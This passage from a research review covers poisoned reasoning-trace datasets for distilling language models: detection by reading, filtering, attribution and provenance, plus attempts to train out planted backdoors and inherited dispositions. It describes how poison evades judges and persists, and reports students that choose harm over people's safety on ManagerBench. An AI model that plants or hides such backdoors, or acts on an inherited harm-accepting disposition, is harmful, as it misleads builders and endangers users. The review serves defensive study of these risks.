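Reading 1,000 traces once would take one person about 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work, assuming 5,000 tokens (about 3,500 words) per trace and a reading speed of 230 words a minute. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $12,500. Checking the reasoning properly might take three times as long. A company could afford this for a small curated set, though training on the set takes only minutes or hours. Reading 114,000 traces once would take about 14 working years.

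A person who reads every trace may still miss the poison. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate different kinds of trace. Those who read R1's traces rated them 3.5 out of 5 for being easy to follow, while those who read short program-written traces rated them 4.8. Readers of R1's traces also rated the mental demand at 4.7 out of 5, even though each person read only five examples. These readers were not looking for poison, and neither Chaudhari and colleagues nor *Phantom Transfer* tested human reviewers.

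The knowledge a reviewer needs also depends on the poison. Anyone can notice that a mention of a VPN is out of place in a chemistry solution, but recognizing a false claim about aromatic molecules takes some knowledge of chemistry. Jiang and colleagues point out that medical experts who can check individual steps are scarce. A dataset like s1K covers 50 subjects, so checking it for false claims would take knowledge of many fields.

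However, a builder needs to find only one of the ten poisoned traces by reading, because it reveals the brand name and a text search can then find the others. Someone who reads 300 randomly chosen traces out of 1,000, which takes about 75 hours, has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the ten ($1 - 0.7^{10}$). This assumes that the reader recognizes the poison, and the method works less well when the poison is a false claim.

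A rater could reduce the number of traces to read by picking out the most suspicious ones. With its looser setting, Gemini would flag about 140 of the 1,000 traces, with an 86% chance of including at least one blended trace. But 140 randomly chosen traces would have a 78% chance, so the rater adds little. It helps much more with added reasoning, where the chance of flagging at least one such trace is above 99%. In a collection of 114,000 traces, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one of ten poisoned traces less than 3% of the time.

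Model raters are cheap, at about $10 to read 1,000 traces if tokens cost $2 per million, so a builder could run several with different instructions. The builder could ask a model to list every product, book and software library in a trace that the question doesn't require, rather than give a general rating. A name that appeared in ten unrelated solutions would then stand out. This might have exposed the VPN brand and the fictional textbook, but nobody seems to have tested it.

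### Comparing the trace with the answer

A trace may look harmless while its answer does not, so a reviewer has to read the two together. The simplest check is whether the trace's conclusion matches the final answer. This would catch many of the factorial examples by Foerster and colleagues if it compared the problems solved as well as the resulting digits.

This check would probably remove few clean mathematics traces, because Phan and colleagues found that models rarely answer correctly when an unaltered trace reaches a wrong conclusion. But it misses Thought-Transfer entirely, because the altered trace still leads to the original answer. It also misses padded traces that end correctly.

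A mismatch between a trace and its answer also doesn't show which one is wrong, and a match doesn't guarantee that either is sound. Bhambri and colleagues' student models sometimes wrote a correct trace followed by a wrong answer, even after training only on correct traces and answers. A builder would therefore do best to keep an example only if the answer is correct, the trace supports it, and the trace contains nothing the question doesn't need.

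### Patterns across the whole dataset

A builder can see some poison only by looking at many examples together. The simplest method is to compare word counts with those in a clean reference dataset. In tests reported in *Phantom Transfer*, a word-count filter caught every example with a conspicuous trigger word and flagged no clean ones. A judge model also caught them all, but flagged 6% of the clean examples.

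The same kinds of filter failed when the poison came from a teacher's preference. The researchers told the teacher, a Gemma model, to love a target such as the United Kingdom and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target, but students from several model families still picked up the preference. The word counts and judges flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, even though one judge had a full description of the attack. The filters flagged clean data about as often.

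This was a hard test for a judge because the attackers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to discard any answer in which it detected the preference. A real attacker could do this too, but the result does not show that a stronger model or a person would miss the signal. The data were also short answers rather than reasoning traces, and every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so removing 6% would leave the other 94% in place.

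Mixing in data from another source may work better against this attack than filtering. In tests of the attack, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for triggers. Poisoned answers to open-ended requests also passed on the preference much more strongly than answers to constrained ones, which suggests that builders should be more suspicious of essays and advice than of arithmetic.

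Hu and colleagues, who recovered teachers' animal preferences from number sequences, used a method that searches the dataset for a hidden instruction. If a teacher wrote the data under a system prompt $s^*$, the average loss of the same model under another prompt $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=H+\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\right].$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability for a reply to question $x$, and $H$ is the randomness of the teacher's own replies, which doesn't depend on $s$. The second term measures how much the replies under the two prompts differ. It is zero when $s$ equals $s^*$ and, under mild conditions, positive otherwise, so the teacher's own prompt predicts the data best.

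The researchers can't try every possible prompt, so they adjust a list of numbers that takes the place of a prompt, ask the model to put those numbers into words, and keep the sentences that best predict the data. In tests with four animals, this produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven other search methods never did, and an eighth did in 7 runs. The method also worked on mixtures of poisoned and unrelated data whenever the mixture still changed a student's behavior.

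The search would probably struggle to find ten altered reasoning traces in a set of 1,000, because it scores its sentences on 256 examples, which would include only two or three of the altered traces. A prompt that mentioned a VPN brand would help predict a few words in those traces, while one that described the usual style of reasoning would help throughout. The method seems better suited to finding a disposition that affects every trace, but the researchers tested it on number sequences and preference data rather than long reasoning.

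### Tracing a behavior back to its examples

With data attribution, a builder trains a trial student, finds an unwanted behavior, and estimates which training examples caused it. The builder can then remove the suspect examples and train the final student on the rest. This is feasible for a small corpus. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on s1K in 3 hours and 20 minutes on four processors.

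The classic method uses influence functions. If $m(\theta)$ measures how strongly a model with parameters $\theta$ shows the behavior, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ is its loss on training example $z$, the estimated influence of that example is

$$I(z)\approx-\nabla_\theta m(\theta)^\top H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta),$$

where $H_\theta$ describes the curvature of the total training loss. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the behavior. The calculation is expensive for large models, so researchers use approximations.

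Work from 2026 suggests that attribution can find harmful examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that small subsets of the training data account for a disproportionate part of models' misaligned behavior, and that removing those subsets reduces the behavior. Methods that use a model's internal activity instead of gradients were orders of magnitude faster, but gradient methods did best when the tested behavior was far from the training data. Chemistry traces that change advice about privacy are an example of such distance. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method based on internal activity and tests it by retraining on modified data and measuring how much the harmful behavior fell. That behavior arose in ordinary preference optimization, without anyone planting it.

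Other results are less encouraging. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that influence scores identified examples that made models more or less misaligned, but the highest-scoring examples differed between models, and the researchers could not explain what made them influential. Wrong and assertive advice tended to score higher, but filtering by these qualities worked less well than filtering by influence. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the real effect of removing or reweighting examples.

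None of these tests appears to involve distilled reasoning traces. In a 5,000-token trace, a few sentences about a VPN may contribute little to the score for the whole example, so a builder might have to score passages separately. Attribution also requires a known behavior, and a builder who never asks the trial student about privacy would not discover the VPN recommendation or have a reason to look for its source.

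### Provenance records

Provenance records show which model wrote each trace, who changed it and when. With a trusted copy of the original traces, a builder can find edits without judging the reasoning. A hash function computes a short code for each trace, and changing even one character almost certainly changes the code. Comparing the codes of the Thought-Transfer copy of s1K with those of the original would identify only the ten altered traces. If the attacker had also reformatted every trace, all the codes would differ, and the builder would have to compare the wording instead.

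This check requires an original, so an attacker can avoid it by publishing an apparently new dataset. Merging collections also often makes sources harder to follow. A builder who trusts the questions but not the traces could have a teacher write new traces, as was done for s1K. At the $2 per million tokens assumed above, writing 1,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $10, far less than reading the old ones. This works only if the teacher shows its traces, and it doesn't protect against triggers in the questions.

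Provenance checks can also miss a compromised teacher. If the teacher has a backdoor or an unwanted disposition, the problem is in its original output, so every trace will match the record. Rewriting the traces doesn't reliably remove a disposition. The record still identifies the teacher, so the builder can test the teacher directly, choose a student with a different base model, or replace part of the corpus with another teacher's solutions.

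## Can inherited behavior be removed after training?

A developer who learns after training that a corpus was poisoned can train a new student on other data. Someone who only downloaded the student, or has no better data, has to train the unwanted behavior out. In published experiments, general-purpose training usually weakened inherited behavior or left it unchanged. Some methods removed planted behavior almost completely, but they work only if the trigger looks out of place or the defender already knows the trigger or the attacker's aim. Hubinger and colleagues had already found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a backdoor can persist through later safety training.

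### How further training could help

The simplest tool is further supervised fine-tuning on clean traces. The developer hopes the student will lose the unwanted behavior while learning other things, since these traces don't train against it directly.

Preference optimization uses pairs of outputs, one marked as better. In the most common version, direct preference optimization, the loss for a prompt $x$ with a better output $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ is

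$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta^+-\Delta^-)\big),\qquad \Delta^{\pm}=\log\pi_\theta(y^{\pm}\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\pm}\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student's probability for an output during this training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before it, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the better output gains probability relative to the worse one. A pair can therefore train the student against an unwanted behavior if the behavior appears in the worse output.

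Reinforcement learning rewards the student for good answers, so it suppresses a behavior only if the behavior appears in the student's answers and lowers their score.

### Students with ten poisoned traces

Chaudhari and colleagues tried to remove a planted behavior that students had learned from ten altered traces. They trained a 14-billion-parameter student for three more passes on clean traces from OpenThoughts-114k, using the same number of traces as the poisoned dataset contained. In another version, they mixed the new traces with the original dataset, presumably including the ten altered ones. They also tested preference optimization on a 3-billion-parameter student, using 10,000 pairs of mathematical solutions.

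| Student | Further training | Attack success rate | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | None | 81% | 50.5% | 86.0% |
| 14 billion | Clean traces | 80% | 48.5% | 85.8% |
| 14 billion | Clean traces and original dataset | 83% | 52.0% | 86.6% |
| 3 billion | None | 60% | 32.0% | 63.8% |
| 3 billion | Preference optimization, one pass | 56% | 31.3% | 61.8% |
| 3 billion | Preference optimization, two passes | 51% | 30.3% | 51.2% |

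Clean fine-tuning had essentially no effect, shifting the rate by one or two points, or one or two replies out of 100. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the student learned the planted pattern as a concept. A simpler explanation is that the clean traces had little to do with the target subject, so they never contradicted the poison. The researchers don't name the planted behavior in these tests, but the 81% rate suggests that it was a recommendation.

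Clean training can work in other settings, as it did for Souly and colleagues when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning. A larger or more relevant clean set might also work on a Thought-Transfer student, but Chaudhari and colleagues tried only one size.

Preference optimization lowered the attack success rate by nine points, though with only 100 test questions, some of that drop could be chance. The loss of skill is clearer, because the student solved 63 fewer of the 500 MATH problems after two passes. Chaudhari and colleagues suspect that the new solutions conflicted with the reasoning the student had learned, so training on them weakened useful and harmful behavior together. They recommend preference data designed to remove the planted behavior, but a developer would have to know the behavior to write such data.

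### Students of a harm-accepting teacher

Tang and Yen ran similar tests on students that had inherited a disposition from correct science solutions. For each of two student models, they compared a copy trained by the original Qwen teacher with one trained by the harm-accepting version. Safety fine-tuning and generic preference optimization used prompts from a public safety dataset, and targeted preference optimization used pairs modeled on ManagerBench. The table shows harm avoidance on ManagerBench, which is the share of scenarios in which the student chose people's safety over its goal. The gaps were computed before rounding.

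| Student | Further training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6% | 31.0% | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety fine-tuning | 3.1% | 3.5% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Generic preference optimization | 52.1% | 39.3% | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Targeted preference optimization | 54.0% | 38.9% | 15.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7% | 28.1% | 16.6 |
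| Granite-4.1-8B | Safety fine-tuning | 7.6% | 4.1% | 3.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Generic preference optimization | 72.5% | 65.5% | 7.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Targeted preference optimization | 62.6% | 55.0% | 7.6 |

Safety fine-tuning nearly closed the gap between students, but only by making all of them choose the harmful option almost every time. It also raised the Qwen students' compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench from about 21% to 60%, and cut all the students' accuracy on new science questions by 13 to 27 points. The cause is unclear, though the lost accuracy suggests this training did general damage.

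Generic preference optimization made all four students more cautious and hardly changed their accuracy. It raised the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen student to 39.3%, above the 35.3% it had before distillation, which is enough if the goal is only to restore the old level. But the choice of teacher still mattered, since the original teacher's Qwen student reached 52.1% after the same training. The gap between the Granite students fell by more than half. All four students also became less willing to proceed when only cheap property was at risk, and in the original teacher's Granite student this rate fell from 86% to 69%.

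Refusal tests would have wrongly suggested that generic preference optimization had removed the inherited behavior. After this training, the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen student complied with 4% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7% for the original teacher's student, but the harm-accepting teacher's student still accepted harm more often on ManagerBench.

Targeted pairs did not close the gap either, even though the researchers knew which disposition they were looking for. The differences that remained after generic training are statistically significant across test scenarios, but that calculation does not account for variation between training runs. This variation changed the Qwen gap by nine points in earlier runs with opposite teachers, so the seven-point Granite gap is less certain than the Qwen gap.

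### Rewarding a model for flagging bad steps

Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Purity*, used reinforcement learning to defend reasoning models against BadChain, which plants a trigger and a false reasoning step in the prompt's worked examples. They built training questions with simulated attacks and rewarded the model for both its result, such as a correct answer in the right format, and its process, such as writing a warning tag before the reasoning or enclosing a harmful step in special tags. The algorithm compares a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above average.

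The table gives the share of answers that followed the attacker's plan, for two models with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | DeepSeek student, before | DeepSeek student, after | Qwen3, before | Qwen3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter puzzles | 20.0% | 12.0% | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 20.7% | 18.8% | 56.9% | 55.7% |
| School mathematics | 22.2% | 20.2% | 55.3% | 52.3% |
| Factual reasoning | 46.0% | 45.0% | 65.9% | 60.6% |

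These gains are small. On school mathematics, the DeepSeek student solved 77.0% of problems normally, 49.3% under attack and 52.9% under attack after the training, so it recovered

$$\frac{52.9-49.3}{77.0-49.3}\approx 13\%$$

of the lost accuracy. Across the eight combinations in the table, recovery ranged from 1% to 14%. However, a comparison model that earned rewards only for the result did worse under attack than an untrained one in seven of the eight. Rewarding correct answers alone is evidently a poor defense.

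Xue and colleagues also found that small changes in training settings shifted the results, and they rarely saw a model ignore the harmful step completely. More importantly, the attack was in the prompt and none of their models had a backdoor, so these results can't show whether the method would remove a behavior that a student had learned from poisoned traces.

### Stronger defenses and what they require

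In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) tested a defense on models with trained-in reasoning backdoors and got much better results. The backdoors added a reasoning step that either multiplied the correct number by a random one or shifted a multiple-choice answer by one letter. For training data, they inserted various odd phrases and symbols into questions and had a clean model write responses that point out the inserted text, ignore it and answer normally. They fine-tuned the compromised model on these responses mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples. They then used preference optimization, with pairs that favored the careful response when a question contained a trigger and the ordinary response when it didn't.

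Before this training, the three models wrote the planted step in 84% to 99% of test cases. Afterwards, the rate was below 1%, even though the test triggers were not used in training. About 1,000 training examples were enough. In a test of each stage on one model, fine-tuning alone caught 90.5% of triggers but wrongly flagged 13.4% of clean questions, while preference optimization alone caught only 12.6% of triggers. Together they caught 98.9% of triggers and wrongly flagged 1.0% of clean questions.

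Truong and Le acknowledge that their defense looks for abnormal text and does not cover triggers based on a subject or context. The VPN recommendation appears in response to ordinary questions about privacy, so the defended model would have no abnormal text to detect, and the same is true of a disposition.

Another defense can work even when the trigger doesn't look odd, if the defender can guess the attacker's aim. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor with a trigger of their own, then trained the model to answer normally when that trigger appeared. This also substantially reduced the success of the unknown backdoor. In their main tests, both backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. They attribute this effect to shared mechanisms, because different triggers with the same aim changed the model's internal activity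 in similar directions. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers planted eight backdoors with different effects and removed them one at a time to see how this affected the others.

If the trigger is known, the defender can edit the model without further training. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared a model's internal activity with and without the trigger to find the direction $b$ associated with the backdoor. This direction overlaps with directions associated with refusing harmful requests, and simply deleting it made the model more harmful. They therefore changed each output matrix $W$ in the edited layers to

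$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^\top)\,b,$$

where the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the refusal directions and $u$ is the part of $b$ outside them. Since $b^\top u=\lVert u\rVert^2$, the new matrix writes nothing along $b$. Since $u$ is perpendicular to every refusal direction, the output along those directions stays the same. A further correction handles the side effects of editing several layers. The method achieved the lowest average attack success rate of the defenses compared, including 0% on attacks that insert malicious code. Kim and colleagues note that existing defenses that need no trigger vary in effectiveness between models and attacks.

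In all three studies, the researchers trained the backdoors into the models directly. A student that inherited only part of a backdoor through its teacher's probabilities might respond differently to these treatments.

### Why the developer needs to know what to look for

A short calculation explains why unrelated clean data does so little. Let $m$ measure how strongly a student shows a behavior, let $\mathcal{L}$ be its loss on the new training data, and let $\eta$ be the size of a training step. One step changes the behavior by about

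$$\Delta m\approx-\eta\,\nabla m^\top\nabla\mathcal{L}.$$

If the new examples have nothing to do with the behavior, the two gradients are nearly unrelated and $m$ hardly changes. Training on privacy questions answered without the brand name would probably work better, but the developer would have to know that privacy was the subject, and nobody seems to have tested this on a Thought-Transfer student.

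Random testing may not reveal which subject triggers the behavior. Suppose one in 500 general test questions concerns online privacy, and the student names the brand in 69% of its replies to those. Then 100 questions have a 13% chance of producing at least one mention, and 1,000 questions have a 75% chance. A single mention would also look like reasonable advice.

### Comparing students with other models

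Comparing the student with its base model from before distillation makes such a mention more informative. In the experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, the base model never named the planted brand. The student named it 69% of the time, so asking both models five privacy questions would almost certainly expose the difference. A developer who doesn't know which subject to ask about could give both models thousands of varied questions and list the products, libraries and claims that only the student mentions repeatedly. Distillation also changes a student in many harmless ways, so someone would have to sort through the list.

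This comparison can miss a disposition. It would have missed the lack of caution in the harm-accepting teacher's students, which showed only when they were compared with the original teacher's students. A developer can compare students this way by training copies of the same base model on different teachers' answers to the same questions. This is cheap for a corpus of 1,000 traces, but for DeepSeek's 800,000 examples it means paying for a second full training run.

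The test also needs repeated training runs and about 230 scenarios per student, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 39.3% and 52.1% at the 5% significance level.

The choice of test matters as much as its size, since the usual tests of harmful requests did not distinguish between students of different teachers. The test of harmful tools did so under all six kinds of pressure when the tool's name was openly harmful. Giving the same tool a harmless-sounding name changed the students' behavior considerably, although the description still stated the harm.

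If two teachers share a tendency, their students will probably share it too, so comparing the students will not reveal it. This could easily happen when both teachers come from the same developer or learned from the same older model. Neither kind of comparison would expose a well-hidden backdoor unless the test questions contained its trigger.
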